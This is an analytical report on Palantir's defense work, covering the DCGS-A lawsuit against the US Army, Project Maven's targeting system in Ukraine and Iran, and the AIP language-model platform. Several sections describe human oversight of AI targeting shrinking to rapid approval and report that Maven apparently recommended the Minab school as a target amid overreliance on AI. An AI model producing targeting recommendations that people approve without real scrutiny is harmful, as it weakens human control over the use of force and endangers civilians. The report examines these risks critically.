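# Michael Steinberger on Palantir's Military AI Work and Alex Karp's Case for Defense Technology

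## The book, the company and the lawsuit against the US Army

*The Philosopher in the Valley* is a biography of Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir Technologies. Its author, Michael Steinberger, is a contributing writer for The New York Times Magazine and was Karp's classmate at Haverford College. Avid Reader Press published the book in November 2025. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Is Alex Karp for real?* that Steinberger had interviewed Karp over six years. Steinberger made his name writing about wine, and Karp told Albergotti that a man who could describe soil, light and grapes was a good choice to describe Palantir. Karp also said he had not read the book.

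Karp has an unusual background for a defense contractor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) recounts that he grew up in a left-wing household in Philadelphia, the dyslexic son of a Jewish pediatrician and a Black artist. He studied philosophy, then law at Stanford, where he met the investor Peter Thiel, and then earned a doctorate in Frankfurt. In the years after the September 11, 2001, attacks, he, Thiel and several younger engineers built Palantir on the idea that software PayPal had used to catch fraud could help catch terrorists. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, invested early.

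Reviewers mostly agree about Steinberger's access but disagree about how he used it. Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025) called the access "extraordinary". Publishers Weekly's *The Philosopher in the Valley* called the book "scattershot business history", and a critic in the New Statesman (2025) thought Steinberger had misunderstood an academic critique of Karp's dissertation. Benjamin Van Horrick, a Marine major, was warmer in The American Spectator's *Flying Too Close to the Sun?*, and read the book as a case study in how Western militaries came to depend on one private firm. Steinberger's closeness to Karp matters most in the chapter on the Army, which covers the lawsuit Karp's company brought against it.

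### What Palantir sells

Palantir's software works on data that its customers already hold. Steinberger told Rogin and Corkery of PBS in January 2026 that the company does not collect, store or sell data. He added that Palantir does not police how customers use the product, a point the company's defenders tend to leave out. Each customer therefore decides how strictly to enforce the software's privacy controls.

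Gotham is the company's original platform for intelligence and military users. It joins data from separate databases so that an analyst can search and map it together. It does this through what Palantir calls the ontology, a model that turns raw records into objects (a person, a vehicle, a unit) and the links between them. Suppose one database holds interview reports, another holds checkpoint logs, and a third lists the sites of roadside bombs. If the ontology links a person named in an interview to a truck whose license plate was logged at a checkpoint, and links the truck to a bombing near where it had stopped, an analyst can move from one record to the next in a few clicks. Van Horrick points out that once an organization has arranged its data around Palantir's model, changing vendors becomes very hard.

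Palantir developed Gotham by placing its engineers alongside CIA analysts and revising the product as the analysts used it. The company calls such staff "forward-deployed engineers", and SuperSummary's *The Philosopher in the Valley*, an unsigned study guide to the book, traces the practice to this period. A later platform, Foundry, does similar work for companies and civilian agencies.

### The complaints about DCGS-A

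The Army had its own system for processing and sharing battlefield intelligence, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), which soldiers called "D-sigs". The first development contract dated from 2001, and Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman all worked on the system. By 2017 the system had cost nearly $6 billion, according to Brill's Fortune investigation, *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (2017).

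A Marine captain who had been an intelligence officer in Afghanistan listed the system's faults for Brill. Users had to switch between views and could never see everything together. A report with a misspelled name would not match other reports on the same man. Officers rarely had a secure broadband connection, and without one their records stayed on a single laptop and their replacements started with nothing. When they did get a connection, the system usually crashed. Some of these are ordinary software faults, but failing to match a misspelled name is the kind of problem an ontology is meant to prevent.

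According to SuperSummary, Steinberger describes DCGS-A as a dangerous failure that contributed to casualties. He says Palantir easily beat it in field tests and soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan sent nearly 30 urgent appeals for Palantir's software, but Army officials still refused to adopt it. Other sources support the general picture. The Washington Times (2016) reported that officers in the war zone wrote memos endorsing Palantir and asked permission to buy it. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Horn (2016) found three formal requests for the platform in the procurement record, two from 2014 and one from February 2015. That is far fewer than 30, but the record covered one procurement rather than the whole war, so the two numbers need not conflict.

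The Marines, meanwhile, bought Palantir's product. Palantir told the Army in 2015 that it had 25 deployments, at every major Marine command, with more than 15,000 accounts at peak use and only eight contractors to support them. These figures are Palantir's own, but the contracts are a matter of record. Brill adds that Marines under General James Mattis gave the product very good reviews in an internal Pentagon survey.

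The public evidence that the Army's refusals led to deaths is mostly testimony, some of it secondhand. Douglas Philippone, the former Army Ranger who ran Palantir's defense sales, told Brill that soldiers had credited the software with saving lives. He may well be right, but linking the refusals to a particular death would require a case where a database already held the warning, Gotham would have brought it up, DCGS-A did not, and the unit would have acted on it in time. Comparing casualties in units with and without Gotham would help only a little, since the units fought in different places against different enemies.

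### The one official field report

The closest thing to official test evidence in Horn's court opinion is a report by the Army Test and Evaluation Command. In March 2012 the command's staff surveyed 57 people who operated Palantir's software in the field and 43 of their supervisors. A general signed the report on April 25. It called Palantir "far superior to the DCGS suite", a judgment that seems to have come from one or more users, and recommended that the Army train intelligence analysts on the software. It also noted that some users in Afghanistan could not reach servers at other bases. Within weeks the command withdrew the report, and on May 25 it issued a revised version. Palantir said the revision left out the favorable comparison and the training recommendation.

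Palantir blamed the Army's intelligence staff, known as G-2, and its chief, Lieutenant General Mary Legere. An Army investigation led by Lieutenant General William Grisoli cleared them later that year. Grisoli concluded that the test command had acted on its own because the recommendations went beyond what such a report should contain. He also found that the command's head made the decision after talking with Legere, and that some G-2 staff had at times "lost some of their objectivity" about Palantir. Legere said under oath that she had objected to one recommendation, for 40 hours of Palantir training in the intelligence school's core curriculum, and had let the testers decide whether to accept her view.

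Even if we accept the first version in full, it shows only what a hundred users and supervisors thought of a product they already had. That is decent evidence about usability but tells us little about casualties.

A laboratory comparison might have provided more evidence, but in February 2009 an Army official canceled a planned evaluation at the Joint Intelligence Laboratory and told Palantir to work through Northrop Grumman instead. Palantir had a contract for a second evaluation, at the DCGS-A program's own integration laboratory, in November 2010, but said that it never took place. Years later the Army's own expert witness conceded that a comprehensive test there would probably have shown Gotham meeting some of the newer requirements. The field tests in Steinberger's account may have been as lopsided as he says. An official report of them would be valuable, but Horn's discussion of the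 test evidence centers on the 2012 survey.

### The Army's reply

The Army answered that critics were comparing a part with a whole. Gotham was a data platform, while DCGS-A took in signals intelligence, imagery, weather and terrain data, had to work with the systems of the other services, and already contained about a hundred commercial products. Somebody had to write the "glue code" that made the pieces run together. The Army's argument has some merit, because an analyst can love one application and hate the system around it even if the application can't replace the system. Legere conceded in her deposition that the Army and the company had talked past each other for years, and that "[b]oth sides misrepresent the capabilities of both."

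The reply does not address the complaint that the existing system crashed. It also does not explain why the Army could not have bought Gotham for the part of the job that Gotham did, which became the subject of the lawsuit.

### From the solicitation to the injunction

On December 23, 2015, the Army asked for bids on DCGS-A Increment 2, a modernized version built around a new data architecture. It wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the system over six years, and it would reimburse the contractor's costs. Palantir sells finished software at a fixed price, and it lacked the cost-accounting systems that the solicitation required and that traditional defense contractors normally have. The Army later argued that Palantir had been free to bid like anyone else. Horn called that argument "somewhat disingenuous", since a compliant bid had to offer development work and Palantir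 was trying to sell a product.

Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency that also hears disputes over federal contracts. It filed on February 16, 2016, the day bidding closed, and lost on May 18. *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016), the GAO's decision, is the best statement of the Army's side. In the protest, Palantir argued that the Army should buy a commercial data platform first and hire an integrator afterward, not that Palantir could meet every need itself. An Army contracting official testified that this would leave the government bearing the risk, because by picking the platform the Army would be implicitly promising the integrator that it worked and would fit. The GAO does not second-guess reasonable choices, and it considered this a reasonable ground for wanting one contractor responsible for everything.

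Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on June 30. Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for the company from the bench on October 31 and issued a 104-page written opinion on November 3.

The case turned on a section of federal procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 2377, which dates from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. A commercial item is, roughly, a product that a company already sells or offers on the open market, and agencies must prefer such items where practicable. Before asking for bids, an agency must research the market. It must then use the results to determine whether there are commercial items that

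- meet its requirements,
- could meet them with modifications to the product, or
- could meet them if the agency changed the requirements to a reasonable extent.

The Army had done plenty of research, but the problem was how it used the results. The Federal Circuit's 2018 appeal decision, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, gives the clearest chronology. In July 2014, a study the Army had commissioned from the nonprofit MITRE Corporation recommended starting from a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform. In January 2015, an internal Army paper named Palantir and IBM as possible suppliers of a stand-alone solution. In July 2015, an Army analysis office rated a hybrid of commercial and custom software the best of three options.

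That same month the Army's Market Research Report reached the opposite conclusion. It stated that three features (data fusion, intelligence support to cyber operations, and an upgrade to the system's shared "backbone") were not available commercially, so the Army could not buy Increment 2 as a commercial product. It gave no analysis for any of the three, and elsewhere in its files the Army had described Gotham as a "fusion and analysis platform". The report also did not address the second and third questions in the statute, about modifying the product or the requirements.

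The requests for information used for the report had a similar slant, asking companies about their experience developing software. Palantir kept answering that the Army should buy a finished platform. Of the 43 respondents to the second request, it was the only one the Army marked "non-responsive". The Army's formal determination that no commercial item would meet its needs is dated July 1, 2016, the day after Palantir sued.

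The GAO had asked whether the Army had a sensible reason for treating the system as one indivisible job. Horn reviewed much the same facts but asked whether the Army had ever determined if a commercial product could do all or part of that job, perhaps with changes. She found that it had not, which in her view made the Army's conduct arbitrary and capricious, the legal standard for setting aside an agency's decision. She barred the Army from awarding a contract under the solicitation until it complied with the statute, but did not order it to buy anything.

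### The 898 requirements

Bryant Choung, a Palantir engineer who served as the company's expert witness in the case, counted 898 requirements in the solicitation and sorted them by how much work Palantir would need to do. His numbers make Gotham look like a nearly complete replacement for DCGS-A.

| How Palantir would meet the requirement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With the product as sold | 581 | 65% |
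| By customary configuration and existing add-ons | 242 | 27% |
| With new add-ons | 75 | 8% |

The first two rows add up to 823, or about 92 percent, and with the third Palantir would satisfy everything. This was a bolder claim than the company had made to the GAO a few months earlier.

This count gives every requirement the same weight. A display option counts as one requirement, and a demand that the system exchange data with the Air Force's might too. If the hard integration work was mostly in the remaining 75, "92 percent" would greatly overstate how well the product met the Army's needs. The Army's expert, Shaun Cronen, did not show that this was the case. He said there was too little information to conclude that Gotham met all the requirements, which is a weaker claim than saying it could not.

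Horn did not need to decide who was right, because a company that protests before an award must show a "non-trivial competitive injury", meaning roughly that the agency's error deprived it of a real chance to compete. Choung's figures helped show that Palantir had such a chance. Horn expressly took no position on whether Gotham could do the job and left that evaluation to the Army. The government did not contest the injury finding on appeal, so the higher court never examined Choung's evidence.

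### The bad-faith claim

Palantir had also accused the Army of acting out of bias. The company lost on that claim, which is the one closest to the story in Steinberger's chapter.

Courts presume that officials act in good faith, so a company alleging bad faith needs clear and convincing evidence, usually of a specific intent to injure it. Palantir's evidence included the canceled tests, the rewritten report, and a 2012 email in which an Army major wrote that G-2's chief information officer, Lynn Schnurr, had an "entrenched animosity" toward the company. Schnurr denied it, and Horn would not rely on the major's impression without knowing its basis. Philippone had also sent the Army a list of 45 occasions on which officials had supposedly blocked Palantir, but in his deposition he could not remember who had reported most of them.

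Horn had "serious doubts" about Legere's claim not to have known what kind of contract the Army was seeking, and she referred to the "unfortunate conduct" of some of its personnel. But she found tension and poor communication, not the malice Palantir alleged.

The government appealed and lost in September 2018. It argued mainly that Horn had invented duties to "fully investigate" and "evaluate" commercial products, when the statute uses only the word "determine". The Federal Circuit read her words as synonyms for "determine" and reached the same result after its own review. The judges said an agency does not have to document its determination in any particular form, but a court must be able to see a reason for it, and the Army had given only a conclusion.

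SuperSummary's outline of the chapter goes from the casualties to the refused appeals to the suit, and ends with the ruling that the Army acted "arbitrarily and capriciously". The quotation is accurate, but because it comes last, a reader could easily take it as a verdict on everything before it. The ruling concerned a solicitation issued in December 2015. Neither court was asked to decide whether the Army was wrong to turn down units in Afghanistan years earlier, or whether anyone died as a result. Van Horrick's review says Palantir won a lawsuit "to break into the entrenched defense establishment", which fairly describes the motive, but what it won in court was the right to have the Army consider its product.

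### What the Army bought afterward

The Army changed its mind and in 2019 chose Palantir for the first deliveries of a redesigned DCGS-A, under an award that could be worth more than $800 million, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. This seems to me stronger evidence than Choung's table that Gotham could do at least part of the job, because the judgment came from the customer rather than the vendor. In the summer of 2025, Palantir received a software and data contract from the Army that The Philadelphia Inquirer put at $10 billion, more than ten times the 2019 figure and well above the nearly $6 billion that DCGS-A had cost by the time of Brill's article. These two awards are not a full list of the Army's purchases outside Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying AI to imagery and targeting, and both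 figures are contract values, not sums the Army had already paid.

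## Project Maven, from Google's withdrawal to the war in Ukraine

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an effort to analyze drone video, a narrower task than targeting. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and nobody ever looked at some of it. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer then working at the Pentagon, wanted AI to review the footage first and identify people, vehicles and other objects. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular object did. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work liked the demonstration and approved the program.

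Most of what the public knows about the next few years comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose history *Project Maven* appeared in March 2026. The Pentagon classifies the program's budget, and for years reporters could not get its records through freedom-of-information requests. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praising Manson's neutrality but acknowledging that her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. One of those sources, Cukor, talked to her every Friday for a year.

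The first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017, went badly. The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the operators soon disconnected it. A Maven contractor later persuaded them to try it again, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. Still, more than half of the detections at that stage were wrong.

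### Google's part

Cukor wanted Google above all other companies. Its research labs DeepMind and Google Brain showed no interest, but its cloud division was looking for customers and took the work. Manson told Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that Cukor hoped to get from Google both algorithms to identify objects in drone video and a user interface, "a kind of Google Earth for war", to show those objects on a map along with other intelligence.

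When Google's employees found out about the company's work on Maven in 2018, thousands protested. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The program's defenders said at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson believes her reporting shows that targeting was the intention from early on, which would mean the protesters' understanding of the project was more accurate than its public descriptions.

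Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its Maven contract ended in 2019. Kraus writes that the Maven team kept using them afterward, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

### Whether Palantir replaced Google

Steinberger said in a December 2025 interview that Palantir replaced Google in Project Maven, according to a summary in Spoken Goods' *Is Alex Karp the Philosopher of Silicon Valley?* (2025). That claim is about half right. Some accounts go further and say Palantir was the main contractor from 2017, but Manson says the company was not involved at the beginning. The confusion may have arisen because Cukor had known Palantir since about 2009 and helped bring its software to Afghanistan in 2011.

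After Google decided to leave, Cukor called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch. He wanted an interface that would put all the intelligence feeds on one screen. Palantir insisted on doing the data analysis as well as the display. It then spent about six months developing a pilot, competing with other companies, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win. He denies accusations that he favored the company, and as far as she knows, no inquiry upheld them.

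Palantir took over the interface half of Google's work and expanded it, while others took on the image recognition. W. W. Norton, on its page for *Project Maven* (2026), credits Amazon, Microsoft and others with the algorithms that Maven used in combat. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the government's satellite imagery, took charge of producing the computer-vision models. Others therefore largely built the software that identifies objects such as trucks, which matters both when Karp claims credit for Maven and when critics blame Palantir for Maven's mistakes.

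Palantir earned little from Maven at first. Its role grew in 2020, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting, and grew much faster after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which the Washington think tank compiled from official demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. In outline, a strike goes through these steps:

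1. Data comes in from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target.
3. The system places these detections on a map, together with friendly forces and civilian populations. Every user sees the same live picture.
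4. An analyst checks the label and can select the object as a target.
5. An algorithm ranks the available means of striking it, by such things as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. A person chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

Much of the gain comes from connecting the steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same process used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. He also told Palantir's conference, Pirate Wires reports, that early Maven had failed because of the military's whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, and that the models could already detect cars and people. That explanation suits Palantir, which sells the workflow, and Manson's account of Somalia suggests the models were a good part of the problem too.

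The standard in Pentagon policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision rather than a decision at each step, though officials often say there will always be a human in the loop. Manson, who watched the system's developers in 2023 and 2024, counted six points in their decision cycle where humans had been involved. Computers were taking over at three of them, and a human was becoming a supervisor at one. People still made the final decision to strike, but one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approval that fast protects civilians much less than approval that takes ten minutes.

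### Speed, staffing and accuracy

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The exercises had no real enemy trying to hide or jam anything. Computers and communications also improved over those twenty years, so Maven can't account for the whole reduction in staff.

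Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The models have presumably improved since then, and identifying an object is only one step toward choosing a target.

At 60 percent accuracy, about 400 of every 1,000 identifications are wrong, and the system relies on people to catch them. If a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, each person has about a hundred times as many to check. Cutting staff that much is safe only if the models have become much more accurate or other checks catch their errors.

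### Two kinds of help for Ukraine

Steinberger's book covers both the Army's use of Maven during the war and Karp's trip to Kyiv. With Maven, American soldiers used Palantir's software and passed on the results, while in Kyiv Palantir offered software directly to the Ukrainians.

The American effort is better documented. The 18th Airborne Corps, which AIChief places in Wiesbaden, Germany, used Maven to track Russian positions and equipment. By May 2022, after some technical trouble, it was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". Each typically gave an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The euphemism and the imprecision let Washington avoid appearing to direct strikes on Russian troops. Ukraine's forces decided what to hit, and they could hit more after the United States sent them HIMARS launchers, which fire GPS-guided rockets. On some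 days the corps passed along 70 targets, and its record for one day was 267. The Spectator's review of Manson's book mentions a Russian missile launcher that was destroyed 18 minutes after being spotted.

Karp crossed the Polish border into Ukraine on foot on June 1, 2022, with five colleagues, and met President Volodymyr Zelensky in his bunker the next day. Bergengruen, who reported on the visit for TIME, writes that Karp was the first leader of a major Western company to meet Zelensky after the invasion. At the meeting, which digital minister Mykhailo Fedorov also attended, Karp told Zelensky he was ready to open an office in Kyiv and deploy Palantir's software for Ukraine's defense. Bergengruen writes that the Ukrainians knew the company's reputation but weren't sure what to make of a man offering such grand promises.

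In his December 2025 interview, Steinberger said that Palantir's work in Maven appeared crucial to Ukraine's unexpected resistance. This is doubtful for the defense of Kyiv, which surprised people most, because Russia had given up on taking the city by early April 2022, a month before the corps was sending targets frequently. Maven probably helped more in later fighting, especially once Ukraine had long-range rockets to fire at the targets the corps found.

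### "Most of the targeting"

Karp has made a much bigger claim, that Palantir is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Checking it would require the total number of targets Ukraine struck and the share that came through Palantir's software. Manson's figures give a rough upper limit for the American channel. If the corps had matched its daily record of 267 points every day for a year, it would have passed along just under 100,000. By Manson's account, Ukraine has produced about four million drones in a single year. A drone isn't a target, many drones only scout or miss, and the two figures come from different stages of the war. Still, there are about forty drones for every point, and that ratio doesn't include artillery.

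Ukrainian units might have found many more targets by using Palantir's software directly, which would count in Karp's favor. Fedorov confirms from memory that Karp made the offer but does not say how many strikes resulted. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer who is skeptical of automatic targeting in general, told Air Force Times that it catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

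"Responsible" also overstates Palantir's role, since other organizations' models did much of the detecting, American soldiers vetted the results, and Ukrainians decided whether to fire. Manson concludes that the system "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine, but that it helped enough for its supporters to win the argument inside the Pentagon. A narrower version of Karp's claim, that Palantir's software had a part in most long-range precision strikes during the summer and fall of 2022, could well be true, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

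### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, three months after Steinberger's book came out. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. The total had reached 5,500 by March 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), whose sources said Israel was also using Maven. After a month the total was 13,000, O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

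Manson cautions that a high number of strikes is not necessarily due to AI, though Central Command says its AI tools have cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. James Mattis, whose Marines had been early admirers of Palantir, said that targetry is no substitute for strategy.

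On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. Pentagon investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

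The immediate cause seems to be that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labeled the school's building a military target when the coding reached Central Command, as people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026). The building had once belonged to a neighboring military base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite photographs showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

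Maven's role is harder to establish, because everything known about it comes from anonymous sources. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg's report, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), also said that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. The two accounts are compatible, because software working from a wrong record will recommend a wrong target within minutes, leaving people less time to notice the error.

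Reports also differ on whether anyone could have seen a warning. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems weren't connected. Palantir had accused the Army's old system of the same failure, and this time it happened in a war run on Palantir's platform. CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that alerts about old intelligence did appear in the Pentagon's target-development platform and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Better data integration might have brought the analyst's note to others' attention, but it would not have stopped officials from ignoring alerts.

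### Dependence on one supplier

The strike did not slow Maven's spread. On March 9, nine days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a formal and lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then asked for $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 to cover Maven and a companion system for managing battles. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users in 2026, but that figure relies on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

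NATO bought its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands, as Terrill reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on November 27, according to Weeks in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (2026), while other Europeans looked for ways to rely less on American defense technology.

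Stanley's office says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Having so much in one system helps users, but it would also make it hard for the Pentagon to leave. Maven survived Google's exit and then Apple's purchase of the firm that had taken over Google's algorithms, because other suppliers can provide detection models. Losing the platform would be much worse, since the data, the map and the strike orders all run through it and the old systems are gone.

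The Pentagon has recognized this danger with the language models it later added to Maven. After a dispute with Anthropic, which had been the only supplier of those models, Undersecretary Emil Michael promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". He made no such promise about Palantir, the system's prime integrator. Google is one possible new supplier. It dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it, and in 2026 it agreed to provide its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. CSIS found it unclear whether Google's models would run inside Maven.

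## AIP and language models in military planning

Language models were a late addition to Palantir's software. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Palantir introduced its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) in a video on April 25, 2023, according to SAN's *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. AIP connects language models to a customer's data and software tools.

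Palantir could move that fast probably because it had already done the tedious work of putting its customers' records in order, and a chatbot that can't find a customer's records is of little use. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar recalled that early customers all claimed their data was integrated when it was actually "a complete mess". Palantir had spent years building tools to fix that.

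Steinberger's chapter on AIP starts with ChatGPT's release and Palantir's rush to respond. The rest is mainly about the company's business, including new corporate customers, a rising share price and entry into the S&P 500 in September 2024. It also covers defense start-ups founded by former employees and Karp's public arguments about AI policy. Steinberger discusses the military uses of Palantir's software mostly in the chapters on the Army and Ukraine. That structure suits an account of the company's finances, but Palantir also pitched AIP for military use, with one of its first pitch videos showing a chatbot helping to fight a war.

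### How AIP answers a question

Suppose a logistics officer asks which vehicles near a certain bridge have less than a day's fuel. A language model on its own has no data on those vehicles and might make up a plausible answer. AIP gives the model a list of the kinds of objects in the customer's ontology and the software tools it may call. The model turns the question into a request for vehicle records. AIP runs the request with the officer's permissions, so the model can't retrieve records the officer isn't allowed to see. The model might then call another tool to calculate distances. Finally, it writes an answer or proposes an action, such as a refueling order, which a person must approve before the software carries it out.

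This design should greatly reduce invented facts about anything recorded in a database, such as a fuel level, because the model can look it up and the officer can open the record and check. Permissions also limit leaks, and a fixed list of tools keeps the model from taking actions nobody has given it.

Other errors get through. The model can misread the question, or retrieve the right record and summarize it badly. If the record itself is wrong, AIP will deliver the wrong fact with a source attached, which may make it more convincing. Permissions can also cause errors, because an officer who isn't cleared to see a crucial report will get an answer that leaves it out, perhaps with no sign that anything is missing. AIP also has no record to look up when the question calls for judgment, such as which of three attacks is best.

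### The 2023 demonstration

Palantir's military video shows both kinds of question. Its main character, as Vice described it at the time, is an operator who monitors activity in eastern Europe. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. AIP alerts the operator that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces.
2. The operator asks for more details. AIP brings up satellite imagery, in which an object-detection model has found a tank.
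3. The operator asks which enemy units are in the area, and AIP estimates what they might be.
4. The operator asks for a closer look, and AIP sends a surveillance drone, which streams back video confirming the tank.
5. The operator asks for ways to attack it. AIP offers three courses of action, one of which is to send a fighter jet.
6. The operator sends the choice up to a commander. AIP then helps organize the jamming of enemy communications.

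The drone is the best safeguard in the sequence because it provides new evidence from a different sensor, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing if the satellite detection was wrong. The estimate of the enemy's units has no such check in the demonstration. If AIP misidentifies a company as a battalion, all three courses of action may share the error, and choosing carefully among them won't correct it.

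The commander can reject all three options but can't easily see a fourth that the model left out, such as waiting. Sankar told Stratechery that the company wanted software to generate possible decisions, play out their consequences and "enable the human operator to select amongst them". A person would still make the final choice, but the software would already have made many smaller ones in drawing up the list.

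Palantir wrote the fictional scenario in the video, so the video isn't evidence of how often AIP is right. The models were also much weaker than today's. They included three open models with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, small enough to run inside a closed military network. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes with the same scenario, but a better model wouldn't correct an outdated record.

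### What is in service

The public record of actual use is less detailed than the demonstration. The best-established use is in intelligence analysis. The Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyze intelligence data through Maven, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune.

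Sankar has since suggested that AI also does much of the work of planning strikes. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 television interview in which he said that planning 1,000 strikes to be carried out in one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He did not separate the language model's contribution from that of the rest of the software, so his claim does not show that commanders now choose from chatbot-written attack plans, as in the video. It does suggest that the video was a fair guide to Palantir's direction.

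Other parts of the Pentagon are much further behind. GenAI.mil, a separate service for unclassified work, gives staff access to commercial models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The same official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the model to an inbox. AIP is meant to fill this gap, since a model without access to data and tools can do little more than chat.

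### Fourteen seconds a strike

Sankar meant his figures as praise for the software, but they also illustrate what critics fear. If 50 people each worked ten eight-hour days to plan 1,000 strikes, they spent 4,000 hours in total, or about four hours per strike. One person planning the same number in four hours has just over 14 seconds for each.

That comparison is somewhat unfair. Software can calculate fuel and routes for a thousand strikes at once, and much of the old planning time surely went into copying data from one system to another. Other people may also review the targets before or after the planner does. But 14 seconds is too short for anyone to look at a recent photograph of a building, read its file and consider whether it might now be a school, so human approval becomes a formality unless somebody else does that work.

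In the interview that Stan summarizes, Sankar answers that targeting is a process and that people are wrong to imagine AI choosing the targets. He is right that a process with several human steps is safer than a machine acting alone, if the people at those steps can tell when the machine is wrong. Former officials told O'Connor that the humans may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

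Some evidence suggests that users trust the systems too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI and staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab school strike. The finding concerns AI in targeting generally, so it doesn't show that a language model made the error. The two causes are also hard to separate, because people with less time have to rely more on what the screen shows.

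Managers can add to the pressure. Another official told Vincent about an order that staff run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted people to learn a new skill. The rule is reasonable for memos, but in a targeting cell it would make setting aside the AI's advice awkward.

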